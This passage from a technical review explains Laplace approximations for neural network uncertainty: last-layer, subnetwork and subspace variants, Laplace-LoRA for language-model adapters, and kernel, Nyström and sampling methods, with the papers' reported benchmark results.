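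MacKay found a version of this inconsistency on the robot arm, where a single decay constant depended on the units of measurement, and gave three classes of weights their own constants. The scale of the hidden signals in a ReLU network is just as arbitrary. If every unit in a layer is rescaled by the same factor, separate precisions for each layer's weights and biases can compensate, just as they do for normalised weights. But each ReLU unit can be rescaled by a different factor, and precisions shared across a layer cannot compensate for that.

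Pal and Rai's solution is to convert the network to a standard form before fitting the Laplace approximation. For each hidden unit, let $w_{\text{in}}$ be the norm of its incoming weights and bias, and $w_{\text{out}}$ the norm of its outgoing weights. The standard form satisfies

$$w_{\text{in}}^{\,1-\rho}=w_{\text{out}}^{\,\rho}$$

for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With $\rho=0$ every incoming norm is 1, with $\rho=1$ every outgoing norm is 1, and with $\rho=\frac12$ the two are equal. The algorithm goes through the hidden units and rescales each one to satisfy the condition. Rescaling one unit disturbs its neighbours in adjacent layers, so it repeats the sweep until the changes are negligible. Convergence is proved only for $\rho=\frac12$, but every run converged within 200 sweeps. In the example, $\rho=\frac12$ turns the weights 2 and 0.5 back into 1 and 1, and $\alpha_\star$ is 0.477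 again. The evidence then serves to choose both $\rho$ and $\alpha$.

An exact minimum under a single decay constant has $\rho=\frac12$, because if the norms were unequal, the penalty could still be reduced. The ambiguity therefore arises only because training stops at a point that is not an exact minimum, which is also the premise Antorán and colleagues start from.

Badly scaled weights can change the chosen precision and the predictions, but ordinary training may not produce them often. Pal and Rai first randomly rescaled a small Fashion-MNIST network in 20 ways. The largest chosen precision was 4.1 times the smallest, and class probabilities for the same image differed by up to 0.26. The standard form removed this variation and reduced the average NLL from 0.391 to 0.364. When they instead trained 20 networks from scratch on this problem, training arrived at nearly the same scale every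 time, and the standard deviation of $\log\alpha_\star$ was only 0.016, compared with 0.356 under random rescaling.

A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that had not been artificially rescaled provides stronger evidence of a practical problem. With KFAC over all layers, the ordinary procedure gave an average confidence of 53% at an accuracy of 77%. Converting the network to the standard form raised confidence to 64% and reduced the NLL from 0.877 to 0.734 and the ECE from 0.248 to 0.130. The network was still clearly underconfident, so its scale was only part of the problem.

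Pal and Rai also compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units. In standard form, the narrower network's log evidence was 12,400 higher. Strongly rescaling the narrower network and weakly rescaling the wider one reversed the ranking in all 400 comparisons, without changing either network's predictions. Rescaling both by the same amount rarely changed the ranking.

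The standard form does not apply to layers followed by batch normalisation, which have a different symmetry, so Pal and Rai restricted the Laplace approximation to the last layer for ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. The trained weights were already close to balanced, and a ResNet-50 had an NLL of 0.759 with or without conversion to the standard form. After random rescaling, the NLL without conversion was 1.036.

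## Restricting the approximation to the last layer, a subnetwork or an adapter

Pal and Rai's restriction to the last layer is common, and the software library that accompanies *Laplace Redux* uses it by default. It reduces the number of weights treated as uncertain from millions to thousands, but ignores uncertainty in all the others. Other methods restrict the approximation to a subset of weights from anywhere in the network, a few directions in weight space, or a small set of weights added during fine-tuning.

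### Only the final linear map

Most networks end in a linear map,

$$f(x)=W\phi(x),$$

where the features $\phi(x)$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer, with a constant 1 added for the biases. Last-layer Laplace fixes every weight that helps to compute $\phi$ and fits a Gaussian over $W$ alone. The output is linear in $W$, so its second derivatives with respect to $W$ are zero. The GGN leaves out only these second derivatives, so here it equals the Hessian. Linearisation is exact for the same reason, and sampling $W$ gives the same distribution over outputs as the linearised formula. As for any linear model, the posterior over $W$ is exactly Gaussian in regression with Gaussian noise, but not in classification.

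With a single output and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the output is a quadratic form in the features:

$$s^2(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top+\alpha I\Big)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

With a last-layer approximation, the variance of a logit is large when $\phi(x)$ is long or points in a direction rare among the training features. With several classes, the covariance between logits $i$ and $k$ is $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma_{ik}\,\phi(x)$, where $\Sigma_{ik}$ is the posterior covariance between the weights of the two classes. The derivatives of the logits with respect to these weights are the features themselves, so computing the Jacobian doesn't require backpropagation.

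A ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,130 weights in its last layer, and their full covariance matrix takes about 105 megabytes. For a ResNet-50 with ImageNet's thousand classes, the last layer has two million weights and the full matrix would take 17 terabytes. KFAC is still necessary there, and its two factors together have about 5 million entries.

The last-layer variance depends on the input only through $\phi(x)$, so two inputs with the same features get the same uncertainty. Take the network $f(x)=c\operatorname{ReLU}(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$ with $a_1=1$, and suppose that $x_2=0$ in all the training data. The data don't constrain $a_2$, so weight decay sets it to zero. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ then have the same feature and the same last-layer variance. In the full linearised network, the output's derivative with respect to $a_2$ is $0$ at $(1,0)$ and $5c$ at $(1,5)$. Since $a_2$ keeps its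 prior variance of $1/\alpha$, the output variance is larger at $(1,5)$ than at $(1,0)$ by $25c^2/\alpha$.

### A subnetwork with a full covariance

*Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2020) models uncertainty in only a small set of weights, which can come from anywhere in the network. The other weights stay at their trained values. The chosen set is small enough that a full covariance matrix is practical.

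Daxberger and colleagues choose the weights by comparing the subnetwork's posterior with the full posterior using the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the weights are independent, it equals the sum of the variances of the fixed weights, so the best subset contains the weights with the largest posterior variances. They assume independence only when selecting the weights, and then compute the full GGN for the selected ones.

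Fixing some weights removes variance, which can be compensated for by multiplying the prior precision by the fraction of weights that remain uncertain. For example, the slope of the two-weight network $f(x)=c\,a\,x$ from earlier sections has a linearised variance of $2/11$ when both weights are uncertain. Fixing $a$ at 1 reduces the variance to $1/(5+1)=1/6$, and halving the prior precision restores it to $1/(5+0.5)=2/11$. The correction is exact here because the output is equally sensitive to both weights, but it can only be rough in a real network.

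In a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data, restricting the approximation to a subnetwork kept more of the full network's uncertainty between the clusters than restricting it to the last layer or using a diagonal Gaussian over all 2,600 weights. On small regression data sets, inference over a subnetwork of a larger network usually gave a higher test likelihood than full inference in a smaller network with the same number of uncertain weights.

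Selecting the subnetwork was harder for a ResNet-18. Daxberger and colleagues first estimated the variances with a diagonal Laplace approximation, which led them to select weights attached to ReLU units that never activate on the training data. These weights keep their full prior variance but have little effect on the output. Estimating the variances with SWAG avoided the problem, because SWAG assigns zero variance to weights whose training gradient is zero. The final subnetwork had 42,438 of the 11.2 million weights (0.38%). Its covariance matrix takes up 7.2 gigabytes, compared with about 500 terabytes for the whole network.

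The table gives the NLL on MNIST digits after rotation. The networks saw only upright digits in training.

| Rotation | Trained network | Random subnetwork | Chosen subnetwork | Diagonal Laplace | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 30° | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 45° | 1.75 | 1.60 | 1.09 | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| 60° | 4.29 | 3.85 | 2.10 | 4.11 | 3.60 |
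| 90° | 7.18 | 6.46 | 3.35 | 7.32 | 6.39 |

The chosen subnetwork did much better than the ensemble at large rotations, while choosing a subnetwork at random helped little. But the chosen subnetwork did worse than the trained network on upright digits. Its ECE there was 0.05 although it misclassified only about 1% of them, so it was underconfident. Part of its advantage on rotated digits may come from lower confidence everywhere, and the experiment did not include temperature scaling, which would have tested this. At 90°, even the chosen subnetwork had a higher NLL than a uniform guess over the ten digits (2.30).

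On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the subnetwork had the best likelihood at every level of corruption, although ensembles and SWAG were more accurate. The ensemble was clearly best at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, and the subnetwork was no better at this than the trained network. Much smaller subnetworks also worked. One with 1,000 weights, whose covariance takes up 4 megabytes, remained competitive with ensembles.

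### Which weights should stay uncertain?

Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, proved that fixing weights always lowers the average predictive variance if the prior stays the same, and that adding weights to the subset never lowers it. A short argument gives the same result at every single input. If $\Omega$ is the full posterior precision and $g$ the gradient of the output, then

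$$g^\top\Omega^{-1}g=\max_v\big(2g^\top v-v^\top\Omega v\big).$$

Fixing a weight restricts the maximum to vectors $v$ that are zero in that weight's position, so the maximum cannot increase. Lowering the prior precision, as Daxberger and colleagues do, changes $\Omega$ and can reverse any decrease.

The best subset of a given size is therefore the one that keeps the most variance. Raha and colleagues average the variance over new inputs from the training distribution. Their large-sample formula for a subset $S$ is equivalent to $\sigma^2\gamma_S/N$, where $\gamma_S$ is MacKay's number of well-determined parameters, computed from the GGN of that subset alone.

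Gradient-Laplace and Greedy-Laplace are two rules for selecting the weights in a subnetwork. Gradient-Laplace keeps the $k$ weights whose derivatives have the largest average square over a reference data set. Greedy-Laplace starts with the $2k$ highest-ranked weights by that measure and selects from them one at a time. At each step, it takes the weight with the largest diagonal entry in the precision matrix, then updates the matrix to account for the weights already chosen.

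The main theorem gives conditions under which Gradient-Laplace finds the best of all subsets of size $k$, with a probability that tends to 1 as the data grow. It assumes that all weights have the same prior variance and that $\Lambda$, the average of $gg^\top$ over the training distribution, is a diagonal matrix plus a positive semi-definite matrix that stays the same under any reordering of the weights. Under the same conditions, choosing the weights with the largest diagonal-Laplace variances gives the worst subset. A second theorem shows that when the off-diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are small, Gradient-Laplace is at least as good as the largest-variance rule. Under a stricter condition, its subset is also at least as good as any subset that shares no weights with it. Greedy-Laplace has no such guarantee.

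Real networks may not satisfy these conditions, because their weights compensate for one another in specific groups. The theorems also require $k^3\log P$ to become small compared with $N$. In an experiment with 463,715 training songs and 98,801 weights, this quantity was three times $N$ even for the smallest subset of 50 weights.

The choice of criterion matters more. A weight usually has a large posterior variance because the output on inputs like the training data hardly depends on it. Keeping such weights is wasteful for predictions on those inputs, which is also why inactive ReLU units cause trouble. On unfamiliar inputs the ranking can reverse. In the example with $x_2=0$, the derivative with respect to $a_2$ is zero on all the training data, so Gradient-Laplace would choose $a_2$ last, although only $a_2$ distinguishes $(1,5)$ from $(1,0)$. The largest-variance rule would choose it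 first. Gradient-Laplace can avoid this mistake if the reference data include unfamiliar inputs.

Raha and colleagues tested how closely each subset reproduced the full network's predictive standard deviations. Both of their rules, Gradient-Laplace and Greedy-Laplace, came closer than the largest-variance rule or the last $k$ weights on the song data (predicting the year of release) and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Greedy-Laplace was clearly better than Gradient-Laplace only on the deepest image network, a ResNet-110.

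They also used the error bars to make decisions. In each of the 16,000 rounds of the "wheel bandit", a program is given a point in a disk and must choose one of five actions. The reward is about 1, except that one action has a reward of about 50 if the point is near the edge, which happens 9.75% of the time. The program draws a possible reward for every action from the predictive distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. The table gives the total reward missed, averaged over 25 runs, with standard errors.

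| Uncertain weights | $k=100$ | $k=500$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance | 47,185 ± 7,275 | 33,796 ± 7,465 |
| Last $k$ weights | 35,340 ± 7,577 | 30,556 ± 7,943 |
| Gradient-Laplace | 38,177 ± 6,905 | 8,212 ± 355 |
| Greedy-Laplace | 21,569 ± 5,895 | 8,617 ± 575 |

Using only the last layer, with 101 weights, missed 30,266, and always taking the action with the highest predicted reward missed 43,299. Both new rules won clearly with 500 weights. With 100 weights, Gradient-Laplace did no better than the last layer, and Greedy-Laplace's lead over the last layer was within the noise. The largest-variance baseline in these experiments used diagonal Laplace and an unscaled prior, so it was weaker than the method Daxberger and colleagues used on images.

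### Directions instead of individual weights

A subset of weights is a restrictive choice, since the data usually constrain combinations of weights. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, keep the $d$ directions in which the GGN has the highest curvature. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the weights are

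$$\theta=\theta_0+Qz,\qquad z_j\sim\mathcal N\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j+\alpha}\Big),$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the trained weights and $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the average loss along direction $j$. The Lanczos algorithm finds the directions from products of the GGN with vectors. Each product takes one forward and one backward pass over the data and does not require storing the matrix. For prediction, they mainly sample $z$ and run the original network, and compare this with the linearised formula.

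The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the data. Ordinary Bayesian inference has $\beta=N/\sigma^2$ for regression and $\beta=N$ for classification. The data determine the highest-curvature directions best, so the posterior variances along them are tiny when the data set is large. Edeling and Coveney therefore prefer a tempered posterior, which divides $\beta$ by $N$. The whole training set then counts as one average observation, and adding data no longer narrows the posterior. For example, 8 successes in 10 trials and 80 in 100 would give the same error bar.

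They also centre the Gaussian on the pretrained weights, which can be far from the MAP estimate of the tempered posterior. For example, with 8 successes in 10 trials, training without a prior gives log-odds of 1.39, but with a standard normal prior the tempered posterior peaks at 0.24. Maximising the evidence over all weights made the prior variance excessively large, so they maximise the evidence within the $d$ directions instead.

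They choose $d$, the number of directions, by adding directions until 90% intervals contain 90% of held-out observations. On a one-dimensional function with 50 training points, the tempered posterior needed 2 directions and the ordinary posterior needed 31. With 1,000 points, the ordinary posterior needed 43, and sampling through the network distorted the mean prediction. With the linearised formula and 50 directions, intervals of two standard deviations contained about 75% of the observations for 100 training points and 40% for 1,000.

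The intervals in this last result look severely overconfident because they include only the uncertainty from the weights, while the observations also contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the posterior were perfect and the data determined all 50 directions well, the average variance of the function would be $0.01\times50/N$. Intervals of two standard deviations would then contain about 75% of noisy observations for $N=100$ and 34% for $N=1{,}000$, close to the reported figures. Adding the noise variance, as the regression formula prescribes, would therefore be a more direct remedy here than tempering.

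In a classification example, tempering reduced the number of valid outputs. Edeling and Coveney perturbed a network with 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. The original network produced 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000, and the ordinary posterior with one to three directions produced about as many. The tempered posterior produced 6,863 with one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. They also describe a related method by Faller and Martin, which chooses directions to match the output covariance of the full linearised model and needs tens to hundreds of directions.

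### Adapters of language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a language model. It leaves each large weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that a layer with input $a$ computes

$$h=W_0a+BAa .$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* introduces Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation only to $A$ and $B$. The paper uses Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and adapters with about 6 million weights in total. The adapters are in the attention layers' query and value matrices and in the output layer. An adapted layer's output is linear in $A$ and in $B$ separately but not in both together, as in the two-weight network $f(x)=c\,a\,x$. Laplace-LoRA predicts with the linearised model.

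Laplace-LoRA treats $A$ and $B$ as separate layers and stores the curvature of each with KFAC. One factor is only 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as $W_0$. Storing it in full would cancel the memory savings of LoRA, so the method builds a low-rank version without forming the full factor. The method added 1–5% to the memory for fine-tuning and roughly 10% to the running time, even though the experiment recomputed the curvature ten times. The Jacobian was also small because the questions were multiple choice, so only the logits of the possible answers mattered.

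The first comparison chose the prior precision by maximising the evidence, without a validation set. The table gives the NLL after 5,000 training steps.

| Questions | Fine-tuned | Ensemble of three | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande, medium | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 2.32 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
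| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Accuracy hardly changed. On the small Winogrande set, where the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.021 when the approximation covered all adapters, and to 0.228 when it covered only the last layer's adapter. A diagonal curvature matrix did not give consistent improvements, although it did in Lee and colleagues' image experiments.

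In the second comparison, a fifth of the training data was held out to tune the prior precision, which also made it possible to compare against temperature scaling. Each entry gives ECE, then NLL.

| Questions | Fine-tuned | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.308 / 2.75 | 0.128 / 0.68 | 0.116 / 0.68 | 0.078 / 0.66 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.249 / 2.43 | 0.063 / 0.58 | 0.038 / 0.56 | 0.048 / 0.55 |
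| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 / 1.64 | 0.046 / 0.90 | 0.056 / 0.94 | 0.075 / 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 / 0.54 | 0.047 / 0.43 | 0.042 / 0.44 | 0.034 / 0.41 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 / 0.71 | 0.072 / 0.67 | 0.054 / 0.66 | 0.035 / 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 / 0.43 | 0.025 / 0.35 | 0.017 / 0.35 | 0.019 / 0.34 |

A single temperature gives most of the improvement over the fine-tuned model. The last layer also nearly matches the full set of adapters, so its weak results in the first table probably come more from using the evidence to choose the prior than from restricting the approximation to that layer. Accuracy on the small Winogrande set was 67%, and a model that gave every answer a confidence of 67% would have an NLL of 0.63, lower than that of any method in the second table.

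Newer methods mostly learn the adapter's uncertainty during fine-tuning. *BLoB* (2024) trains a Gaussian over $A$ with independent entries by variational inference, and *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also trains end to end. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) still works on a finished adapter. It searches for the largest noise level that leaves performance on a reference set nearly unchanged, so it needs no curvature matrix. The next table gives NLLs from *Bayesian-LoRA* for models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on that data set and four unfamiliar subjects.

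| Test questions | BLoB | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Computer science | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Engineering | 1.81 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| Law | 2.01 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| Health | 1.94 | 1.35 | 1.20 |

Laplace-LoRA did worse than both newer methods on familiar questions but better than BLoB on every unfamiliar subject. Performance was poor in absolute terms, and on law all three methods had a higher NLL than the 1.39 obtained by giving each of the four options equal probability.

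These tests are less informative with current models. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, repeated the usual protocol with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so a Bayesian adapter there takes a lot of computation mainly to calibrate a model that already answers most questions correctly. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with both BLoB and the training-free method. On Winogrande, the differences between methods disappeared as the training set grew.

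Samplawski and colleagues therefore added tasks on which fine-tuning makes a larger difference. On one of them, matching a plotted curve to its equation, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6% and reduced the NLL from 1.92 to 0.09. So ordinary fine-tuning does not always make a model overconfident, although it did on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, where accuracy rose by only one percentage point and the NLL rose from 1.75 to 4.76.

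## Computing the full linearised model at scale: kernels, samples and sketches

Other methods keep every weight uncertain, rather than fixing most of them, and approximate the computation. Many start from the Gaussian process form of the linearised network, whose kernel matrix has one row per training output instead of one per weight.

### The same error bars from a kernel

If the prior on the weights has covariance $S_0$, which is $I/\alpha$ when all weights share one prior precision, the kernel of this Gaussian process is

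$$k(x,x')=J(x)\,S_0\,J(x')^\top .$$

This kernel is large when the same changes to the weights would move both outputs. Now stack the Jacobians of all $N$ training inputs $X$ into one matrix $J_X$ with $NC$ rows, where $C$ is the number of outputs, and let $\Lambda$ contain the loss curvatures $\Lambda_n$ along its diagonal. The posterior covariance of the weights is $\Sigma=(S_0^{-1}+J_X^\top\Lambda J_X)^{-1}$. The Woodbury identity, a standard rule for inverting sums of this kind, rewrites it as

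$$\Sigma=S_0-S_0J_X^\top\big(\Lambda^{-1}+J_XS_0J_X^\top\big)^{-1}J_XS_0 .$$

Multiplying by $J(x)$ on both sides gives the predictive covariance:

$$J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\big[k(X,X)+\Lambda^{-1}\big]^{-1}k(X,x).$$

The term $k(x,x)$ is the prior variance, and the data reduce it by the amount subtracted. If $k(x,X)=0$, the training data say nothing about the output at $x$, which keeps its full prior variance. (For a softmax, $\Lambda_n$ has no inverse because adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Replacing the inner inverse with $\Lambda^{1/2}\big[I+\Lambda^{1/2}k(X,X)\Lambda^{1/2}\big]^{-1}\Lambda^{1/2}$ avoids the problem.)

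The two-weight network $f(x)=c\,a\,x$ from earlier sections has Jacobian $(x,\,x)$ and prior precision 1, so $k(x,x')=2xx'$. At $x=3$ the prior variance is 18. Conditioning on the training points at 1 and 2, with unit noise, reduces it by $180/11$ to $18/11\approx1.64$, which matches the weight-space result.

The kernel form requires an inversion that takes $O((NC)^3)$ operations instead of $O(P^3)$. The table shows the size of each matrix at four bytes per entry.

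| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, $P$ | 11 million | 25 million |
| Weight-space matrix | 500 terabytes | 2,500 terabytes |
| Training outputs, $NC$ | 500,000 | 1.3 billion |
| Kernel matrix | 1 terabyte | 7 million terabytes |

The kernel form is much smaller for CIFAR-10 but far too large for ImageNet. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer used a small subset of the training images. They also treated the outputs as independent, which splits the problem into $C$ separate matrices.

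The neural tangent kernel is $k$ with $S_0=I$. The theory of very wide networks usually evaluates it at the random initial weights, while the linearised Laplace approximation evaluates it at the trained weights, so that it reflects the features the network has learned. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) compared the two choices on a particle physics problem, using the network's output as the prior mean of a Gaussian process that was then fitted to the data. The kernel at the initial weights gave a reconstructed curve whose peak was too low and whose error bars were far too narrow, while the kernel at the trained weights gave error bars that were slightly too wide.

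### Features from a sample of gradients

If the kernel were an inner product of short feature vectors, the large matrices would disappear. Suppose that $J(x)J(x')^\top\approx\varphi(x)\varphi(x')^\top$, where $\varphi(x)$ has $C$ rows and only $K$ columns. The predictive covariance then becomes

$$\varphi(x)\Big[\sum_n\varphi(x_n)^\top\Lambda_n\varphi(x_n)+\alpha I\Big]^{-1}\varphi(x)^\top ,$$

and the matrix to invert is only $K\times K$. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, construct such features with the Nyström method, which estimates a kernel's main components from a random sample:

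1. Draw $M$ random pairs of a training image and a class, and compute the gradient $g_m$ of that class's logit for each pair.
2. Form the $M\times M$ matrix of inner products between these gradients, and find its $K$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and their eigenvectors $u_k$.
3. Combine the gradients into $K$ directions in weight space, $v_k=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}\sum_m u_{k,m}\,g_m$.
4. Use the features $\varphi(x)=[J(x)v_1,\dots,J(x)v_K]$.

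Deng and colleagues used $M=2000$ and $K=20$. The directions $v_k$ are orthogonal unit vectors, so the method amounts to a linearised Laplace approximation in which the weights can move only along these 20 directions. In the two-weight network, every gradient points along $(1,1)$, so a single direction reproduces the variance of $18/11$ exactly.

In a large network the restriction loses variance. Deng and colleagues bound the error in the posterior covariance by a term that shrinks as the Nyström approximation improves, plus the prior variance $1/\alpha$, which better sampling cannot remove. The full posterior keeps the prior variance in any direction orthogonal to all the training gradients, but the Nyström version has no variance there because it only includes combinations of training gradients. The missing variance has little effect for inputs like the training data but could have a large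 effect for unfamiliar ones.

The table gives results for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Variational fine-tuning starts from the trained network and optimises a Gaussian with independent weights.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 94.4 | 0.252 | 0.037 |
| Nyström features | 94.4 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Variational fine-tuning | 94.4 | 0.188 | 0.016 |
| Linearised, last layer | 94.4 | 0.213 | 0.022 |
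| Linearised, diagonal | 92.9 | 0.843 | 0.480 |
| Linearised, KFAC | 89.8 | 1.174 | 0.579 |

The KFAC version's average confidence was only about 32%, a failure that Deng and colleagues could not explain. These networks contain batch normalisation, so one possible cause is the problem described earlier with maximising the evidence at the trained weights.

On ImageNet the gains were smaller. For a ResNet-50, the Nyström features lowered the NLL from 0.962 to 0.948 and the ECE from 0.037 to 0.018. For ViT-B, a vision transformer, the NLL fell from 0.700 to 0.695 and the ECE from 0.039 to 0.022. The baselines did not include temperature scaling.

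Deng and colleagues also found that as they fitted the covariance to more CIFAR-10 images, the test NLL fell and then rose. More data narrow the posterior, and they suspected that it narrows too quickly when the model is wrong. Last-layer Laplace had the same problem, and tuning the prior precision only partly solved it. They recommend adding images to the sum above until the NLL on validation data starts to rise. Stopping early has much the same effect as treating the number of data points $N$ as a tunable parameter, as Ritter and colleagues did, so validation data again help set the width of the error bars.

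### A sparse Gaussian process centred on the network

Sparse Gaussian processes summarise the training set by $M$ representative inputs $Z$, called inducing points. The usual versions also approximate the mean, which would change the network's predictions and could make them less accurate. Ortega, Rodriguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid this by using separate sets of inducing points for the mean and the covariance. They show that, if the trained network belongs to the space of functions that the kernel defines, some set of points and coefficients reproduces it as closely as desired. There is then no need to find that set, because the trained network can serve directly as the mean. Only the covariance remains to be fitted:

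$$k(x,x)-k(x,Z)\big[k(Z,Z)+A^{-1}\big]^{-1}k(Z,x).$$

This is the exact formula with $Z$ in place of the training inputs and a learned matrix $A$ in place of $\Lambda$, as if there were only $M$ artificial observations with noise covariance $A^{-1}$. The method learns $Z$ and $A$ by maximising a lower bound on the evidence. It can use small batches of data, so the running time grows more slowly than the size of the training set.

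The inducing-point formula starts from the full prior variance and subtracts only what the inducing points explain, so an input unrelated to all of them keeps its prior variance. By contrast, the Nyström approximation gives such an input little or no variance if its gradients are orthogonal to the chosen directions. In a one-dimensional regression problem, 20 inducing points gave error bars close to those of the exact linearised model. In larger experiments, Ortega and colleagues found that the inducing-point method performed comparably to or better than KFAC, Nyström features and posterior sampling, with less computation.

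*Sparse Function-space Representation of Neural Networks* (2023) also converts a trained network into a sparse Gaussian process, but computes the equivalents of the learned quantities without further optimisation. The resulting model can take in new data without retraining the network.

### Posterior samples from least-squares problems

We can also draw samples from the full Gaussian without computing its covariance. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, fit the linearised model to random noise. For each sample, draw a vector of weights $z_0$ from the prior and noise $\varepsilon_n\sim\mathcal N(0,\Lambda_n^{-1})$ for each training example, and minimise

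$$\frac12\sum_n(J_nz-\varepsilon_n)^\top\Lambda_n(J_nz-\varepsilon_n)+\frac\alpha2\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives the minimiser

$$\zeta=H^{-1}\Big(\alpha z_0+\sum_nJ_n^\top\Lambda_n\varepsilon_n\Big),\qquad H=\sum_nJ_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n+\alpha I .$$

The vector in brackets has covariance $\alpha I+\sum_nJ_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n=H$, so $\zeta$ has covariance $H^{-1}HH^{-1}=H^{-1}$, which is the posterior covariance. Stochastic gradient descent can solve this problem without forming $H$. A sampled output is then $f(x;\theta_*)+J(x)\zeta$.

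Random noise is hard to fit from small batches, because each batch pulls the solution in a different direction. Antorán and colleagues therefore rearranged the objective so that all the randomness enters through the regulariser:

$$\frac12\sum_n(J_nz)^\top\Lambda_n(J_nz)+\frac\alpha2\lVert z-z_1\rVert^2,\qquad z_1=z_0+\frac1\alpha\sum_nJ_n^\top\Lambda_n\varepsilon_n .$$

The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same minimiser. The regulariser's gradient is known exactly at every step, and only the data term must be estimated from a batch. On a small digit classifier, the rearranged objective gave more accurate samples even with batches one sixteenth the size.

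The samples also yield MacKay's update for the prior precision, $\alpha\leftarrow\gamma/\lVert\theta_\star\rVert^2$, evaluated at the linearised optimum $\theta_\star$. Here $\gamma=\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}G)$, where $G$ is the data part of the GGN, and this trace is the average of $\zeta^\top G\zeta$ over posterior samples $\zeta$. Antorán and colleagues use the g-prior described earlier and alternate between updating $\alpha$ and drawing new samples.

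This method does not restrict the covariance, and its errors come from the limited number of samples and from incomplete optimisation. With 64 exact samples, a variance estimate has a relative standard error of about 18%. On digit classifiers with up to 46,024 weights, small enough for the exact linearised posterior to be computed, predictions from 64 samples were closer to the exact ones than those from KFAC or a diagonal matrix, and the gap widened as the networks grew. With a single prior precision, the sampled updates reached the exact method's value in about three rounds, whereas KFAC converged to a different value and the diagonal form diverged. Separate precisions for each layer did not converge within 15 rounds, even with the exact covariance. The precisions of all layers but the last kept growing, because the last layer's features alone were enough to fit the labels. This is a further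 reason to doubt layer-wise precisions chosen using the linearised model.

For larger networks, Antorán and colleagues scored joint predictions as well as single ones. They resampled groups of five test images, with repetition, to make sets of 40, and scored the probability the model gave to all 40 labels together. Suppose an image appears ten times in a set, and the model gives two classes a probability of about 0.5 each. If it treats the ten labels as independent, the correct labels get a joint probability of about $0.5^{10}$, or 0.001. If it accounts for all ten labels being the same, the joint probability can be close to 0.5. The table gives the NLL for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

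| Method | CIFAR-100, single | CIFAR-100, joint | ImageNet, single | ImageNet, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.40 | 55.9 | 0.936 | 37.4 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.90 | 31.1 | 0.815 | 26.9 |
| Linearised, KFAC | 1.12 | 29.4 | 1.449 | 29.8 |
| Linearised, samples | 1.07 | 26.8 | 0.924 | 29.8 |
| Samples, $\alpha$ ten times smaller | – | – | 0.917 | 22.0 |

Ensembles were clearly better on single images, while sampling was better on joint predictions for CIFAR-100. The best joint result on ImageNet came from setting the prior precision by hand. Each round of updates on ImageNet took about 26 hours on a specialised chip, and $\alpha$ was still falling when the computing budget ran out after six rounds. On CIFAR-100, one round with two samples took 45 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for KFAC. Antorán Cabiscol says the ImageNet experiment appears to be the first Bayesian inference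 at that scale that does not assume independence between some of the weights.

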